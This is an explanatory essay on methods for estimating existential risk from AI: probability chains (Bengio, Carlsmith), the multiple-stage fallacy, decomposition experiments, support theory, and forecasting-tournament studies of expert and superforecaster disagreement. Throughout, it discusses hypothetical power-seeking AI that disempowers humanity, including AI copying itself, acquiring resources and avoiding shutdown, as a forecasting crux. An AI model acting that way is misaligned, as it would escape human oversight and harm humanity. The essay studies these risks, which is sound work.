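Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests a chain short enough to work out on paper. He asks readers to judge four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

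- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned
- D: if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe

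If PA, PB, PC and PD are the four probabilities, the risk is approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It equals 1 minus the chance that neither happens, which is (1 − PB) × (1 − PC). The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

Hana is nearly sure cheap superhuman AI is coming, but she thinks few people will misuse it or lose control of it, and she has some faith in the defences. Leo doubts it will arrive within ten years but expects serious trouble if it does.

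Hana (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6): 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.4 = 0.9 × 0.28 × 0.4 ≈ 10%

Leo (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5): 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

If a company published a working recipe for an affordable superhuman AI, PA would become 1 for both of them. Their other numbers would stay the same, because those were already conditional on A being true.

Hana: 0.28 × 0.4 ≈ 11%

Leo: 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 33%

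Leo's estimate of the risk has more than tripled, while Hana's has hardly changed. The question of whether cheap superhuman AI is coming is a crux for him but not for her, and they couldn't have learned this by comparing their original answers of 10%. Forecasters use conditional trees to search for such questions more systematically.

The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true. They may not be, since careless companies and lax access rules would make both more likely. The error this could cause is limited, because Leo's risk would be 7.5% if B and C overlapped as much as possible and 12% if they never happened together.

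The chain also helps estimate how much a policy might lower the risk. Hana's 10% assumes no action to reduce it. Bengio remarks that cutting the number of people with access to such an AI by a factor of 1,000 would lower the risk by almost the same factor. If everyone with access is equally likely to cause B or C, and they act independently, Hana's 0.28 falls to 1 − 0.72^(1/1000), or about 0.0003, and her total risk falls from 10% to about 0.01%.

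### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain, from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is longer. It divides the argument that what he calls APS systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. APS systems are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

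Twelve people reviewed the argument, and most gave their own numbers for each premise. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares his original numbers with three reviewers' numbers and the superforecasters' medians.

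| By 2070, given the premises above | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
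| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No answer | 70% | 98% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% | 44% |
| Total they gave | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

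Wallace and the anonymous reviewer reach the same total from nearly opposite beliefs. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely to be feasible by 2070, but that enormous damage is very probable if the first three premises are true. The anonymous reviewer thinks APS systems are very likely to be feasible by then, but that people would probably catch the problem in time even if all three were true. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, the risk would be 17% by Wallace's numbers and 2.5% by the anonymous reviewer's.

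The superforecasters' lower total is also misleading on its own, because they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. They were much more optimistic about the last three, at 0.5% compared with his 25%. Someone who tried to change their minds with evidence that alignment is hard would be arguing for a premise they already found more likely than Carlsmith did. Forecasting skill is also less relevant to the last premise because, as Carlsmith points out, whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe is substantially a matter of ethics.

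The twelve reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Thorstad's was the lowest because of a few extreme answers, including 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Those two alone multiply to 1 in 200,000.

Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. Putting low and high estimates into the chain gave him a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He didn't revise the probabilities of the separate premises in his note about the change, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or had become more worried about what they would do.

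Combining several people's chains also causes a problem, because the product of their median answers for each step can differ from the median of their totals. The superforecasters gave an overall probability of 1%, but multiplying their median answers gives only 0.2%. Part of this gap may come from the way the answers were combined. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two steps. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

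Averaging can also make the estimate too high. Hana and Leo both put the risk at about 10%, but averaging their answers to each of Bengio's statements and then applying his formula gives 13%. Bengio recommends avoiding this by multiplying the answers within each set first, then averaging the products.

### Chains that start from the answer

Hana and Leo gave their beliefs first and calculated the risk afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work in the other direction. Their chain has four components:

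- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, given that it arrives
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing, given that it takes over
- p₄: it can't correct its goals when that becomes necessary, given that they were good at first

Disaster can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later, so

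p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

This equals p₁p₂ × (1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)), which has the same form as Bengio's formula. The two routes needn't be independent here, because p₄ applies only when the goals were good at first.

Growiec and Prettner then chose values that roughly reproduce the probabilities of doom on PauseAI's list. These are some of them:

| Whose published figure | Published figure | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result |
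|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% |
| Hinton | 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Bengio | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

They warn readers not to attribute the components to the people named, and say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. The warning is necessary because infinitely many other combinations would also give 20%, and Amodei's published figure gives no reason to prefer the ones in the table.

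The exercise does show how much a total risk figure leaves out. In this model the best future, with explosive growth that benefits everyone, requires an AI that takes over, has good goals and can correct them. The values for Musk's figure give that future a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65%, and those for Amodei's give it 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 11%, although the two risks are similar.

The three chains also estimate the probability of different events, a common problem with estimates of "doom". Bengio's statement B is about people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves such cases out, and so do Growiec and Prettner.

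### Two recent estimates of about 3%

A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recently used a chain to explain why doom is far from certain. The reviewer listed five things that could prevent it, and judged each on the assumption that the others had failed:

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
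| Current training methods turn out to be enough for alignment | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 30% |
| AI attempts something terrible, fails, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. This estimate covers only misaligned AI. The reviewer put the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

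Most of the reviewer's optimism comes from the two steps about alignment, so a reader who disagrees can start with those. If each probability were 20% instead of 70%, the total would be 18%.

Another writer, who had debated Shapira at a forecasting festival in 2025, reached 2.76% by 2040 in a different way. This writer's chain gave 31%, which the writer then multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expect AI to go well, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seem to expect the same. (Such factors should multiply the odds rather than the probability, which would have given 3.8%.) The two totals are almost identical, but the first writer is optimistic about alignment, while the second mostly trusts other people's optimism. Evidence that alignment is hard should therefore alarm the first writer but would hardly affect the second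 unless the superforecasters and developers changed their minds too.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave each a probability of 50%, which made the total 0.5⁶, or about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

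Yudkowsky accepts that a low number may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. But he thinks the method goes wrong in three ways.

The first is that people judge the steps too independently. To judge a later step well, they have to imagine that every earlier step has already happened and ask what else would probably be true. Even people who know this tend to adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

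A made-up model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with a probability of 40%. Someone who didn't know which he was would give any single stage 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, just as Silver did. But the chance of passing all six is

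0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%

which is seven times as high as 0.5⁶. After four successes he is probably a strong candidate (87%), and the chance that he passes the last two stages is 72%, close to what the markets said.

The same mistake may affect the 2.6% estimate. If current training methods aren't enough, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, which makes better methods less likely to work too. The reviewer said that each number assumed the others had failed, but still gave both steps 70%. Lowering the second to 40% would double the total to 5.2%.

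The second problem is that a chain can leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith admits his own does. A company might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or an AI that doesn't count as an APS system might seek power. He thinks such cases would add a percentage point or two.

Yudkowsky thought missing routes had little to do with Silver's error. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious account that calls the fallacy "purported", gives an example of a missing route from the same race. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that no fight took place.

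The third problem is that people prefer moderate probabilities. Many would feel overconfident giving a step 95%, so adding steps pushes the total down regardless of the subject. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step chain more than 11%. A sceptic who wants a low number will also be tempted to list more steps.

This preference favours whichever outcome the chain doesn't describe. Giving each of six steps a 50% chance makes the risk 2% if catastrophe requires all six, but 98% if survival does. Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Similarly, Lifland thinks in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how it could avoid catastrophe may bias everyone's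 estimates downwards. Without using a chain, Bensinger argued in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of these chains reply that the chain rule is true, so the fallacy can only be a misuse of it. People can condition more carefully, add routes the chain left out, and assign a step a 95% probability if they believe it.

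Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. Yudkowsky called his long list of steps a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional, that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest, and that he would love cryonics to work. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

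Another participant defended Yudkowsky's first point. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storing a body would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. The technology to revive people would then be more likely too. Adjusting about 30 steps for such surprises is very hard, even for someone trying to do it.

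Carlsmith anticipated the objection, and says that shorter arguments have their own fault, because a person who judges the conclusion directly, or in two steps, may not notice how many things it requires. Some events do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got 5%. He didn't consider this a strong test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

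These replies show that a careful person can use a chain, but not that most people's answers are careful enough. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If Carlsmith's first five numbers were each too low by a factor of 1.2 (40% instead of 48%, for example), the total should have been 13% instead of 5%. His revised estimate was also above 10%, but nothing shows that he reached it by correcting such errors.

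Kokotajlo's answers suggest a practical solution, which is to ask people for an overall probability as well as one for each step. His six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65% and said he was worried about the fallacy. The survey of superforecasters included a question about whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the probability they would have given without the chain. Asking for an overall probability adds one question, and a large gap between it and the product gives respondents a reason to reconsider their steps or their overall judgement.

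### Experiments on splitting up a judgement

Nobody can yet check whether chains make people's estimates of AI risk more accurate. Psychologists have tested a similar method on questions with known answers. People estimate several parts of a quantity and multiply them, instead of estimating the quantity directly.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon ran an early test of splitting up questions in 1975, using questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. They concluded that splitting up a question usually improves accuracy and is unlikely to reduce it, and that it helps most when people are very unsure of the answer. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found a benefit in 1988.

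MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed both studies and reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate missed the truth, so if the right answer is 100, estimates of 200 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 2. They separated questions with very large and uncertain answers from the rest.

| Study and type of question | Typical error of direct estimates | Typical error when people estimated the parts |
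|---|---|---|
| 1975, three questions with very large, uncertain answers | 18 | 5.7 |
| 1975, one other question | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1988, six questions with very large, uncertain answers | 99 | 3.0 |
| 1988, five questions with smaller, less uncertain answers | 1.8 | 2.3 |

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran an experiment with 280 people and ten questions. Splitting up the question improved estimates for five of the six questions with answers of at least seven digits. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in a year were wrong by a factor of 93, and estimates built from parts by a factor of 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse for three of the four questions with answers of four digits or fewer. Direct estimates of how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were wrong by a factor of 5, and estimates built from parts by a factor of 47.

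Decomposition failed on the question about Argentines because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. Respondents disagreed about each part as much as they did about the answer, and even their typical estimate of the US population was wrong by a factor of about 2. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the method works when the answer is hard to estimate directly, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. For example, if two parts are each 20% too high, multiplying them gives a result that is 44% too high.

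Other experiments from the same period partly support this. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, a 1993 study by Hora and colleagues found that splitting up the question helped with three quantities of at least eight digits. In another 1993 study, Henrion and colleagues gave participants the US population, and the participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

The method also reduced overconfidence slightly. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be that close, but 9% were.

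It's doubtful how far these results apply to AI, because the experiments used quantities listed in almanacs, whereas a chain about AI consists of probabilities for events that may never happen. If the results carry over, they suggest that a chain would help someone whose direct estimate is a tiny number such as 1 in 15 million, because people handle extreme numbers badly. It may not help someone who hesitates between 5% and 20%, and could make their estimate worse.

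The condition about errors is the most worrying, because a person who is generally too relaxed about AI will probably be too relaxed about every step. The condition that the parts be easier to judge than the whole seems more likely to hold for some steps than for others. There is already evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much less about whether people could recover after a power-seeking AI did a trillion dollars' worth of damage. MacGregor and Armstrong's test would compare how much people disagree about each step with how much they disagree when they judge the whole directly. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers can't settle this, because most of their totals are just the steps multiplied together.

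### Support theory and the opposite bias

A list of alternative routes can raise an estimate just as a list of required steps can lower it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this, and psychologists have a theory that explains it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

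s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of an event usually reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole:

s(whole) ≤ s(first part) + s(second part)

Tversky and Koehler cite an experiment in which people judged the chance that a car had failed to start because of something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. The average answer was 22%. When the question named specific possibilities, such as the ignition system, the average rose to 44%.

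The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 for someone and "no AI catastrophe" has 8, so they answer 20%. If they are instead asked about an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a war that AI starts, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the supports total 3.5 and the answer rises to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI. This may also be why AI Impacts got a higher median when it mentioned people losing control of AI in its question.

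Naming ways things could go well should have the opposite effect, because it increases the support for "no AI catastrophe". The reviewer who reached 2.6% listed five things that could prevent doom, which may have made survival seem more likely, and multiplying the probabilities may have lowered the estimate of doom further. In Bengio's formula, the two biases work against each other. Naming two routes to disaster, misuse and misalignment, tends to raise the estimate, while multiplying three factors tends to lower it.

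The two biases may not cancel out. Suppose someone's well-considered estimate would be 10%. If a survey splits the risk into five required steps, they should give each about 63%, because 0.63⁵ is about 10%. If they cautiously say 55% each time, their overall estimate is 5%. If the survey instead lists five separate routes, they should give each 2%. If naming the routes makes each seem twice as likely, the total is 20%. The two results differ by a factor of four, although the person's beliefs are the same. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to answer about the steps, the routes or only the overall question.

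## What forecasting studies found about the sources of disagreement

Multiplying a chain of probabilities shows how one person reaches a risk estimate, but not why another person's estimate is very different. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have studied such differences by bringing together people who disagree, letting them argue for weeks or months, and asking what would change their minds.

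### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers gave them incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that helped others do so.

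Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every danger, but the difference was much larger for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report these figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and say that neither group persuaded the other much. Even after months of discussion, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

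The experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI. When they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. For instance, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that level in 2025, five years earlier than the median expert expected and ten years earlier than the median superforecaster did.

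By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups did worse on AI. Superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public also underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it less.

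This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' timelines but a weaker one to discount their estimates of extinction, because someone can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics contest and right that such an AI won't kill anyone. The mistake matters more if a person's risk estimate depends heavily on expecting slow progress, but the tournament wasn't designed to measure that dependence.

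### How to find and score a crux

The institute's next studies looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe one way of finding them in *Conditional Trees*. It has four steps:

1. An interviewer asks an expert how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events before that date would change the estimate.
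2. Question writers turn each event into a forecasting question that will have a clear answer by a stated year, such as 2030.
3. Forecasters estimate how likely the answer is to be yes. They also estimate the risk of extinction if it is yes and if it is no.
4. Researchers score the question by how much the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, on average.

The events form a tree because an expert can go on to name what would matter next if the first event happened.

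The score in the last step, called the value of information, uses a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when they think an event is as likely as not. The value of a question is

H(risk now) − P(yes) × H(risk if yes) − P(no) × H(risk if no)

Suppose Iris puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will be caught copying itself to other computers by 2030, and that the risk would be 30% if this happened. Her estimates are consistent only if the risk would otherwise be 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

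Value: 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.064

Learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction would remove all of her uncertainty, which is 0.469. This question is therefore worth 0.064 ÷ 0.469, or about 14% of the maximum.

A question about a more dramatic event can be worth less. If Iris thinks an AI-caused disaster has a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise her estimate from 10% to 60%, that question is worth only 2.4% of the maximum, because she will almost certainly learn that the disaster didn't happen, which would lower her estimate only to 9.5%.

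McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters rate them. They then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The new questions that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the most informative was whether AI systems in some country would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or keep at least 5% of adults from voting. It scored 3.6% of the maximum for informativeness, compared with 0.3% for a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test.

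The superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align advanced AI. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small. Profession also isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, since most of the experts were worried about AI and most of the superforecasters weren't.

McCaslin and colleagues hoped to separate timelines from risk, so they looked for experts with each combination of short or long AI timelines and high or low concern. But 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. They recruited the three superforecasters partly to make up for the shortage of less worried experts. The interviews suggested that people with shorter timelines were more worried, but the sample contained too few exceptions to show what drives their views. Anyone can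 now try the method on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of public questions about the risk of extinction with and without each of four indicators.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the participants hadn't talked for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard a good case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

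The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs every two weeks to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

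Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the study defined it. The definition covered extinction, and a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count.

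The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030. The question that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

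| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Combining their odds gives 22%, so the difference they can expect after the answer is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

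which is only about 1 point, or 5%, less than before. They would also come closer only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then relax slightly. If it found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's.

Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes only 1% likely. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't think it likely that they'll be much more worried later. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their current estimate would already have to be above 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. This limits how much researchers could learn about the sceptics' reasons from any question about the next few years.

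Several popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median person in both groups wouldn't change their estimate at all on learning whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, or whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with different goals would all seek power and resources, but neither would change their estimates on learning whether four peer-reviewed papers had shown it, since some participants thought such papers would be easy to produce.

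### What a well-known name is worth

One question came close to using people as anchors. Forecasters considered whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their probability of an existential catastrophe had halved. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question with an answer by 2030. If the researchers did say so, the group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change.

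The answer would therefore probably increase the disagreement between the groups. A concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower that estimate to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with Riley would stay at almost zero either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the expected difference between their estimates would grow from 30 points to about 33.

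The sceptics' most informative question was a similar one, whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than copying their peers. One sceptic saw no reason to follow the alignment researchers, because "they seem to think very differently to me".

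For a scale between Christiano and Yudkowsky, this suggests that the two names mean more to people who already take AI danger seriously.

### Which beliefs the groups disagreed about

The forecasts from the same study also show roughly which of the four beliefs the groups held in common.

| Belief | Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
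| Takeoff speed | The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Takeoff speed | By 2030, the computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% |
| Alignment difficulty | By 2030, there is a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have thought about it carefully accept | 5% | 5% |
| Alignment difficulty | AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
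| Tractability | By 2030, the US requires tests of AI systems before release | 10% | 80% |

The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The typical sceptic therefore expected centuries to pass between AI that can do most mental work and AI that dominates the world. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need humans, robots would improve slowly, and companies and governments might not use powerful AI widely even if they could.

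The groups also agreed on the chance that researchers would solve alignment by 2030, which both put at 5%. They disagreed about how bad it would be to leave the problem unsolved. A solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's. The sceptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone, and that AIs trained on human data would probably absorb human values. The concerned group argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to take resources from people.

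In the forecasts on tractability, the concerned group was far more confident that the US would require tests, but less confident that society's response would be enough.

Rosenberg and colleagues also name a source of disagreement outside the four beliefs: whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. This explains only part of the difference, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question required the death of 60% of humanity instead of everyone.

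These answers suggest that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, in the sense of how readily AI develops dangerous goals, accounted for more of the disagreement than timelines did, but they don't measure how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the sceptics to assume the concerned group's view on one question, keep their own views on the rest, and estimate the risk again.

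Some of the disagreement wasn't specific to AI. Sceptics tended to list the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the many that would have to go right for it to survive, so each group's list favoured its own conclusion. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, whereas the concerned group thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as AI.

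### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI or its misuse over a much longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of the outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
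| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cites this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each median comes from a separate set of answers.

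Both the outcomes and the period changed in this comparison. The concerned group's final estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, its estimate was less than five times the sceptics'. Widening the outcomes therefore reduced the relative difference between the groups more than extending the period did. In percentage points, the difference grew from 20 to 27 with the wider outcomes, and fell to 10 only when the period was extended to 1,000 years.

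The two groups may also agree less than they appear to. Participants in both stressed how little anyone can know about the distant future, and people who feel that way may well choose moderate numbers. The sceptics still had worries about AI. They gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would greatly reduce human well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure, and one of them called a 1% risk of extinction "a high risk". A scale that covers only this century may place someone at its calm end who is quite worried about the next century.

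### What changed as AI advanced

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month since summer 2025. Surveying the same people repeatedly can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in who is answering.

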